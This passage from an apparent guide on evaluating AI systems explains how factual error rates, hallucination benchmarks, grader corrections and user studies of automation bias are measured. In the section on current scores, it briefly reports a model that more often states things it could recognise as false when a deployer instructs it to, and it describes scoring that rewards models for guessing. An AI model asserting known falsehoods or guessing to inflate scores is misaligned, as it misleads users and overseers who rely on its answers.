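The study is more realistic than BBQ because the requests came from real users, but it measures how a chatbot treats the person typing, whereas a hiring audit measures how a model treats an applicant whose résumé a recruiter pastes in. An employer who wants to know how its own screener treats applicants has to test that screener with its actual prompt, job descriptions and cut-off.

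## Measuring how often a model's answers are wrong

A paired test can show that a model answers two people differently, but not whether either answer is true. To measure factual errors, a tester collects a sample of answers and compares them with the correct answers. The error rate depends on what the tester counts as an error, which questions are in the sample and how reliable the checking is.

### What counts as an error

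Suppose a user shows the assistant a letter refusing a benefits claim and asks how to appeal. The answer can fail the user in several ways:

- It can contain a *false statement*, such as a deadline of 60 days when the real one is 30.
- It can contain an *unsupported statement*. The assistant might say that the letter sets a 30-day deadline when the letter mentions no deadline. The statement about the letter is wrong even if 30 days happens to be the rule. Equally, an answer can match its source exactly and still be false because the source is out of date.
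- It can make a *harmful omission*. Everything in the answer is true, but it leaves out that payments will stop unless the user asks for them to continue.
- It can be an *abstention*, in which the assistant says that it does not know. This is not a factual error, but the user still has no answer.

A tester who looks only for false statements may prefer a different model from one who also looks for omissions. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested models from several companies on about 1,500 questions about images. Human annotators had listed the essential facts for each question. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers and covered most of the essential facts in 59.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided contradictions less often (58.8%) but covered most of the essential facts more often (67.7%). An answer counted as accurate only if it passed both checks, which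 44.1% of GPT-5's answers and 46.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's did.

A simple error rate also counts a trivial mistake the same as a dangerous one, such as a wrong dose of medicine. One answer in this test described a mural and included all four essential facts, but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature.

### Counting by claim, by answer or by user

If an answer contains 20 claims, and each independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The error rate is therefore 1% if the tester counts claims and 18% if the tester counts answers with at least one false claim. A user who reads ten such answers has an 87% chance of seeing at least one false claim.

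Errors within an answer are rarely independent. An assistant that confuses two drugs may get the dose, the side effects and the interactions wrong in the same answer. If 1% of claims are false and each answer makes 20 claims, the share of answers with an error could be anywhere from 1%, when the false claims fill whole answers, to 20%, when no answer contains more than one. A tester therefore can't work out from the claim rate alone how many answers contain an error.

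How large an improvement looks also depends on whether the unit is a claim or an answer. According to Aigazine, a news site that summarised OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the share of incorrect claims fell from 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a drop of 47%. The share of answers with at least one major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%, a drop of 34%.

### Short questions with known answers

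The easiest way to measure errors is to ask questions that each have one short, settled answer, which a grader can mark quickly. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. A typical question asks for someone's date of birth or the university where they studied. The paper leaves open whether a model that does better on short-answer questions also makes fewer errors in long answers.

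Even short questions can have bad answer keys. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong labels, ambiguous questions and many near-duplicates in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Their *SimpleQA Verified* cuts the set to 1,000 questions and corrects some of the answers.

A model's score can change with the choice of questions. The benchmark's developers used an F1 score, which combines a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as they removed or corrected questions with conflicting sources and allowed a range for numerical answers. It fell to 55.6 when they then dropped questions that three leading models had all answered correctly.

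Test makers filter out easy questions because questions that every model answers correctly don't help compare models. For its test of knowledge from memory, FACTS kept only questions that five open models had all got wrong. The error rate on such a test is useful for comparing models, but it greatly overstates how often they are wrong about everyday matters.

A model's accuracy when it answers from memory is also a poor predictor of its accuracy when it has a search engine or a document. The table shows the percentage of accurate answers in three of the FACTS tests.

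| Model | From memory | With web search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |

The tests use different questions, so the gap between two columns does not measure the benefit of search. But the models' ranking changes from column to column. When answering from memory, o3 did slightly better than GPT-5, but when it relied on a document, it was accurate only about half as often as GPT-5. All five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. An employer who wants an assistant to answer questions from a staff handbook should still look at document tests before memory tests.

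### Why guessing raises a score

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a student who is unsure should always guess. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers compete on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to train models that guess.

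Some errors start in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate on such facts after this stage should be at least about the share that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to say when it does not know, but scoring that rewards guesses discourages this.

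For example, suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, getting 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 45 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 45.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 50% | 45% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 50% | 82% |
| F1: the harmonic mean of those two | 50 | 58 |
| Net score: right answers minus wrong ones | 0 | 35 |

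Model A is more accurate than Model B but does worse on every other measure. It gives five more right answers and 40 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, Model B scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 5 ÷ 40, or an eighth of a point.

Kalai and colleagues propose that testers choose a confidence level t and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

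p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model does best by following the instruction. The penalty is 1 point for a level of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

With a penalty of 9, model A scores −400 and model B scores −45, so a model that never answered would beat both. That ranking may be right for questions about drug doses, but most users asking about films would prefer a few mistakes to constant refusals. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. A tester who states the penalty in the instructions can at least check whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

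The argument shows that guessing raises a model's score under the usual scoring methods, and the survey shows that these methods are common. Neither shows how many errors would disappear if benchmarks changed. To avoid errors, a model must also be able to predict when its answers are likely to be wrong, and better scoring alone does not guarantee that.

### Current scores

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a net score of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A software agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, and the models must answer from memory. The prompt states that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A grading model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example,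 if the correct heating value of a fuel is 24.8, an answer of 25 is partly correct.

The firm also reports a *hallucination rate*, the number of wrong answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct, including abstentions. It therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the correct answer, not how often its answers are false. In the earlier example, model A has a rate of 100% and model B 18%.

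The table combines the November 2025 launch results with those of the current leader. The published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate are enough to calculate the other figures approximately.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
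| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, and only three models scored above zero. The top score later rose to 33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 44 with GPT-6 Astra. It reached 67 with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. That version, introduced in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the change of questions does not explain the rise. Memorisation of the published questions does not seem to explain it either, because models score almost the same on the private ones.

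Claude Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors than the older models, but its hallucination rate is higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's. It fails to give a fully correct answer to only 21% of the questions, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of those. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate on the current list, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A small model can get a low rate by declining most questions, so the rate is of little use without the model's accuracy.

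Which result matters more depends on how serious a mistake is. A model with a 4% hallucination rate that got half the questions right would be wrong on only 2% of all questions. Its net score of 48 would be well below Fable's 67, but if each error subtracted 9 points instead of 1, it would score 32 and Fable would score −29.

Providers' own results show the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Judged on accuracy alone, it would have looked like an improvement. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 more often follows a deployer's instructions to state things it has the information to recognise as false, when the likely harm is low. A test without such instructions would miss those false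 statements.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later restored the original ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test setup. A difference that small matters little when a model is wrong a third of the time, but it roughly halved Astra's reported rate.

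Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives hardly any details of the hallucination test and omits the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't calculate a margin of error. They also can't compare the figure with Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, because the two tests use different questions and may define the rate differently.

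### Checking long answers

Most answers from an assistant are longer than a name or a date. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a long answer into short claims and checks each one against a source. The sentence "She was born in Lyon in 1950 and studied law" becomes three claims, about where she was born, when she was born and what she studied. The score is the share of claims the source supports. In their tests, ChatGPT scored 58% at the time on biographies of people with Wikipedia pages.

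Splitting an answer into separate claims shows where the errors are, but the percentage of supported claims can mislead. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 90%. Adding 20 obvious, supported claims raises the score to 95%, but the answer still contains the same two unsupported claims. The method also does not count omissions, and it marks a true claim as unsupported if the source does not mention it.

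The FACTS document test instead grades each answer as a whole. Models answer questions about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), and a single unsupported claim fails the answer. The researchers also fail answers that do not address the request, because a model could otherwise pass by saying very little. For example, when asked why a company's revenue fell, it might reply only that the company had faced challenges.

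Longer answers have an advantage on tests that give points for each useful fact, such as HealthBench, which grades health advice against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) deducts points for long answers to stop models from raising their scores through length alone. On the version for clinicians, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7.

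### Correcting for the grader's own errors

People cannot check hundreds of thousands of claims, so testers usually rely on an *automated grader*, a model that judges another model's answers. The grader makes mistakes too. To correct for them, testers compare the grader's verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of answers.

Suppose the grader flags 10% of answers as wrong. The human checks show that it catches 80% of the answers that are really wrong and correctly clears 95% of those that are right. If r is the true error rate, the flagged answers consist of 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones:

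0.10 = 0.80r + 0.05(1 − r)

Solving for r gives (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 67 are wrong. The grader flags about 53 of them, along with about 47 correct answers, so nearly half its flags are false alarms. This correction works the same way as the one for mistaken racial labels.

The corrected error rate is sensitive to the grader's false alarms. If the grader passes 97% of correct answers instead of 95%, the corrected rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%. False alarms can also make the difference between two models look smaller than it is. If the original grader flags 10% of one model's answers and 7% of another's, the corrected rates are 6.7% and 2.7%. The first model's flagged rate is only 43% higher than the second's, but its corrected rate is two and a half times as high.

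Real graders can be much worse than the one in this example. The FACTS researchers compared possible graders with human ratings of 320 answers based on documents. People had judged 68 of the answers, or 21%, to contain an unsupported claim. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out what three of the graders did:

| Grader | Answers flagged | Faulty answers caught (of 68) | Sound answers flagged (of 252) |
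|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 115 (36%) | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 (23%) | 33 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13 (4%) | 10 | 3 |

As a grader, GPT-5 would have overstated the error rate by 15 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than half of the faulty answers and flagged 42 sound ones. These mistakes nearly cancelled out, so its estimate of the error rate was close to the one from human grading. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often, on 81% of the answers, but a grader that approved everything would have agreed on 79%. The researchers chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and averaged their verdicts, partly because models tend to judge their own answers favourably.

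The correction assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on new answers as on the human-checked sample. But a new model may write in a style that the grader misjudges more often. Haas and colleagues ran SimpleQA's grader ten times on each answer to find cases where its verdicts differed. The verdicts were often inconsistent for answers that added extra information, gave an approximate number or said that the information was hard to find. For example, they varied for an answer of 180 stars per hour when the reference answer was 200. A tester who compares several models should therefore have people check a sample of answers from each one.

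### Reviews of real conversations and products

Benchmark questions may not resemble what people ask. Providers can draw questions from real conversations, but how they choose them affects the result. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

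OpenAI warns that these error rates are much higher than the rate in ordinary use, because the sample consists of conversations already known to contain errors. The sample also leaves out errors that no user noticed, which may be the ones most likely to cause harm. A random sample of conversations would avoid both problems, but someone would have to check answers on every subject people ask about.

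Experts can check a model's answers within their own field. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters review about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news, in 14 languages. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%.

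The rate of major inaccuracies is closer to a factual error rate than the 45% figure, which is not the share of answers that were false. The broadcasters have an interest in how assistants use their journalism, and the assistants have changed since the journalists reviewed them in 2025.

An older study shows why a product's error rate needs to be reported with its rate of useful answers. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested paid legal research tools on about 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each did so about 17% of the time, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

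All three tools searched legal databases before answering, so access to good sources did not eliminate errors. The products have changed since then, so the percentages are out of date. Current tests also examine whole pieces of legal work. One test, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement.

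AI search tools can also attach a real fact to the wrong page. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong, with rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The study shows that a link beside an answer is not enough evidence that the source supports the answer. People rarely search this way, so the study does not measure how often an ordinary search summary is false.

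### Averages and the users behind them

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 95% of an assistant's users receive wrong answers 4% of the time, and the other 5% receive them 24% of the time. The overall rate is 5%. If an update lowers the majority's rate to 3% and raises the minority's to 30%, the overall rate falls to about 4.4%, and the provider can report an improvement.

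In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) looked for such differences in answers about disability. They wrote 234 neutral questions and nine versions of each that mentioned a type of disability. In one pair, the neutral question was how parents can support children's education at home, and the disability version was how they can support children with vision impairments. A grading model scored the answers from 21 models for accuracy, relevance, completeness and clarity. They then counted how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% lower than the answer to the neutral question.

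GPT-4o's answers were worse by this measure for 49% of the disability questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's for 29%. Across all models, the share ranged from 36% for sensory and cognitive disabilities to 48% for speech impairments. Some errors would have made the advice useless. One answer recommended captions for people with impaired vision, and another a screen reader for people with impaired hearing.

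These percentages are not factual error rates, because the score also covers qualities such as clarity. They also leave out the questions for which the disability version received the better answer, and random variation alone would produce many drops and about as many rises. However, the researchers reported that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a significantly lower average score on questions about vision. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats disabled people worse, because a question about a specific disability demands more specialised knowledge than a general one. But it does mean that disabled people may get less reliable help with the questions they need to ask. The models are now old, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

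Language is another source of differences. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with questions in 12 languages about facts that appeared in only one language's Wikipedia. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card, the model answered only 12.1% of the questions wrongly, but said it was unsure on 55.2%. These figures are averages over the 12 languages, so they do not show whether speakers of one language received more wrong answers than speakers of another.

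Models that check for errors can also behave differently across languages. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 models on medical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each note with an error had a correct counterpart that differed by one sentence, and the models classified each note separately as correct or containing an error. Random guessing would get both notes right in 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models did worse.

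The usual scores did not reveal this failure. A model that says every note contains an error gets an F1 score of 0.67 when half of them do, although it cannot tell any faulty note from its correct version. The same model could also flag too many errors in one language and miss them in another. The study gave the models no examples or special training, and none had more than 70 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to the largest models.

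A correction for an automated grader's mistakes that is calculated in English may be wrong in other languages. Suppose a grader flags 10% of an assistant's answers in both English and Japanese. In English it catches 80% of errors and passes 95% of correct answers, so the true error rate is 6.7%. If in Japanese it catches only 50% of errors and passes 98% of correct answers, the true rate there is 16.7%. A tester who relied on the uncorrected figures would conclude that the assistant serves both groups equally well, when its Japanese users receive wrong answers two and a half times as often.

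## Testing what people do with the model's output

People sometimes catch a model's errors before they cause harm, so the error rate alone doesn't measure harm. People also ignore correct answers, leave out facts the model needed, or trust it on questions they could have answered better alone. To measure these effects, researchers have to study people using the model.

Suppose 70% of claimants can find the right appeal deadline on their own. An assistant gives the right deadline to 90% of those who ask. Of the people who receive a right answer, 85% end up with the right date, because the rest misread it or don't believe it. Of those who receive a wrong answer, 30% find the right date anyway. The share of users who end up with the right date is:

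0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 79.5%

The assistant helps, but its users do worse than the assistant alone. A model that never made a mistake would raise users' accuracy only to 85%. If clearer wording led 95% of users to use a right answer, users' accuracy would rise to 88.5%, even with the model's current error rate.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, as when a recruiter interviews an unqualified applicant because screening software gave them a high score. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the computer did not prompt them, as when the recruiter overlooks a good applicant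 whom the software did not flag. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make both kinds of error more likely.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an older experiment, found that correct software alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. If those effects held elsewhere, such software would reduce errors overall as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 40% of cases. But some patients would still suffer errors that their doctors would not have made without it.

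Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a model's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers chose the error rate, so the study measures how people respond to a wrong suggestion but not how often a real product would mislead them.

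### How to design a user study

Researchers usually assign people at random to do a task with or without the model. They also run the model alone on the same task. They compare the two groups to measure what the model adds, and compare the assisted group with the model alone to measure what the people add.

The tasks in a study should resemble real work. A study of a résumé screener, for example, should use real job descriptions and give recruiters the usual number of applications and the usual time to review them. Some of the model's outputs should be wrong, or the study can't measure automation bias. The study should mainly measure decisions, such as whom the recruiter invites to interview, because people's opinions of a tool are a poor guide to its effect on their work.

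Researchers should also fix the main outcome, the sample size and the rules for excluding data before they see any results. Otherwise they could test many outcomes and report only the few that look significant by chance.

A 2024 trial shows why the model-alone comparison is useful. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model, had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it probably made poor use of it. Without the model-alone score, researchers might have concluded that the model lacked the medical knowledge to help. However, the written cases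 already contained the relevant facts, which someone in a clinic has to get from the patient.

Later trials found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In another, from 2026, physicians diagnosed better with a model than with conventional resources, whether they saw its output before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

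### Biased recommendations and human reviewers

Many employers rely on human reviewers to catch an AI screener's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers correct a racial bias. They recruited people in the United States through an online research site and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them.

For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers had checked that these four résumés were about equally good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision in which a participant chose that person.

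Participants first chose candidates without any recommendations. In three further rounds, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI model, but that the researchers had set to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of three real embedding models. The severely biased recommendations included every candidate of one race and none of the other.

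Because participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, they had to pick two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner. The impact ratios are calculated from those choices.

| Recommendations | Model favoured White candidates | Reviewers favoured White candidates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
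| None | – | 49% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 0.98 |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 0.58 |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0.57 |

Without biased recommendations, the reviewers treated the groups almost equally. With moderate bias, they reproduced the model's preferences almost exactly, and the impact ratio fell below the four-fifths threshold. They resisted severe bias slightly, with a ratio of 0.58, but the design did not allow a ratio below 0.50, so this is close to the worst possible result. The pattern for low-status jobs was similar.

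Participants who called the model's recommendations poor could still be swayed by them. They were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the model strongly favoured the other candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make choices up to 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

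These results weaken the case for human review as a safeguard, especially because a reviewer who sees only one shortlist may not notice a pattern across hundreds. Explaining the model's output to reviewers may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate even when the software showed visual explanations.

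The study probably overstates how closely a professional recruiter would follow a screener, because most participants had little or no hiring experience. The qualified candidates were also about equally good, so a participant lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. A recruiter might overrule the model when one applicant is plainly better. But the experiment is more realistic for applicants near a cut-off, many of whom are hard to tell apart. An employer could run the same test on its own recruiters, with its own screener's scores.

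### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

Human reviewers can also benefit from a model that checks their work. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o. It reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green signal for no concern or a yellow one for advice the clinician may open. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

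*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other clinicians, the software recorded its alerts without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

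Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These results cover March and April 2025, after Penda had begun coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved. In the month before, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and chance could explain both. Clinicians had been leaving many alerts unresolved, and slow software had delayed some alerts.

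Some of the improvement may reflect better notes instead of better care, because the raters judged written records and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the comparison group said they were not feeling better. That difference was not significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

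A later trial at Penda made patients' health its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They recorded a *treatment failure* if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

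Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the assisted group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, although the raw rate was slightly higher with it. The two groups had different mixes of clinics, and one clinic treated 23% of the assisted patients but only 9% of the others. The 95% interval ran from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit. In absolute terms, the tool could have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one more.

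Experts again rated care better with the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that they would judge the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Better decisions may take longer than 14 days to affect patients' health, and many patients with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does. The researchers had also planned the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

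### Why reviewers followed one model and resisted another

Clinicians at Penda often followed the model too little, whereas people in the hiring experiment followed it too closely. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The experts judged the clinicians' response justified in 28.4% of cases.

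The settings differ in several ways that could explain this. Penda's clinicians had professional training and a patient in front of them. The tool's comments usually appeared after they had entered a decision, so following them meant changing their minds and sometimes taking back what they had told the patient. The hiring participants saw the recommendations before they chose, and agreeing took no extra effort. No experiment has varied these features one at a time across both settings, so the effect of each is unknown.

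Wilson and colleagues deliberately biased the recommendations to see how reviewers would respond, whereas the Penda studies measured the average effect of a tool that was usually right. A tool can cause some errors while reducing the total, and the average effect would not show the errors it caused.

Two studies of pathologists in 2026 counted those new errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw a model's estimate and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the model's advice moved the expert's estimate across an important threshold. It corrected 29 wrong judgements and overturned 38 right ones, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

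*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Pathologists adopted a wrong prediction that made their diagnosis worse in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so its errors misled them about 10% of the time. The 0.2% figure describes the harm from this model in this trial, while the 10% figure is more useful for predicting what would happen with a less accurate model.

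Real consultations do not always show signs of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a specialist's appointment. The researchers looked for the chatbot's influence in the physicians' notes, and a classifier could barely tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's report from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence that physicians did not copy the report wholesale, but comparing notes this way would not reveal an occasional bad decision.

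### When the user is a member of the public

Unlike clinicians and recruiters, members of the public may not know what information matters, so they may leave out the symptom that makes a case urgent. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Many wanted to learn more before deciding whether to see a doctor.

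Most tests of this use involve no members of the public. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. Clinicians wrote the descriptions, so the study did not measure how well people describe their own symptoms or whether they would follow the advice. The figure also depends on the test's format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that changing only the required answer format could move a model from 0% to 100% correct on a single case.

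Testers can use a language model to play the user, which is cheaper than recruiting people. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* used simulated patients to test six models on 1,273 medical exam questions. Turning each question into an ordinary conversation changed accuracy by at most six percentage points. When the simulated patients gave accounts distorted by their beliefs about what was wrong with them, accuracy fell markedly for every model. This suggests that distorted accounts can reduce accuracy more than the conversational format does, provided that the simulated patients behave like real ones.

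Comparisons in other fields give reason to doubt that simulated users behave like real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks involving AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and seldom became frustrated or left things unclear, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the agents more favourably than people did. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing, and also found a large gap.

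Simulated users represent some groups of people less accurately than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers of an online shop with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulation made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. It was least accurate as a stand-in for speakers of African American and Indian English. A provider that relied on simulated users could therefore miss that its assistant serves these speakers badly.

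Simulated users are still useful for finding faults before real people are exposed to them. But before testers use simulations to report how often people succeed with an assistant, they should check the simulations against a sample of real users, including the groups most likely to have trouble.

### Long-term effects, rare harms and replaced models

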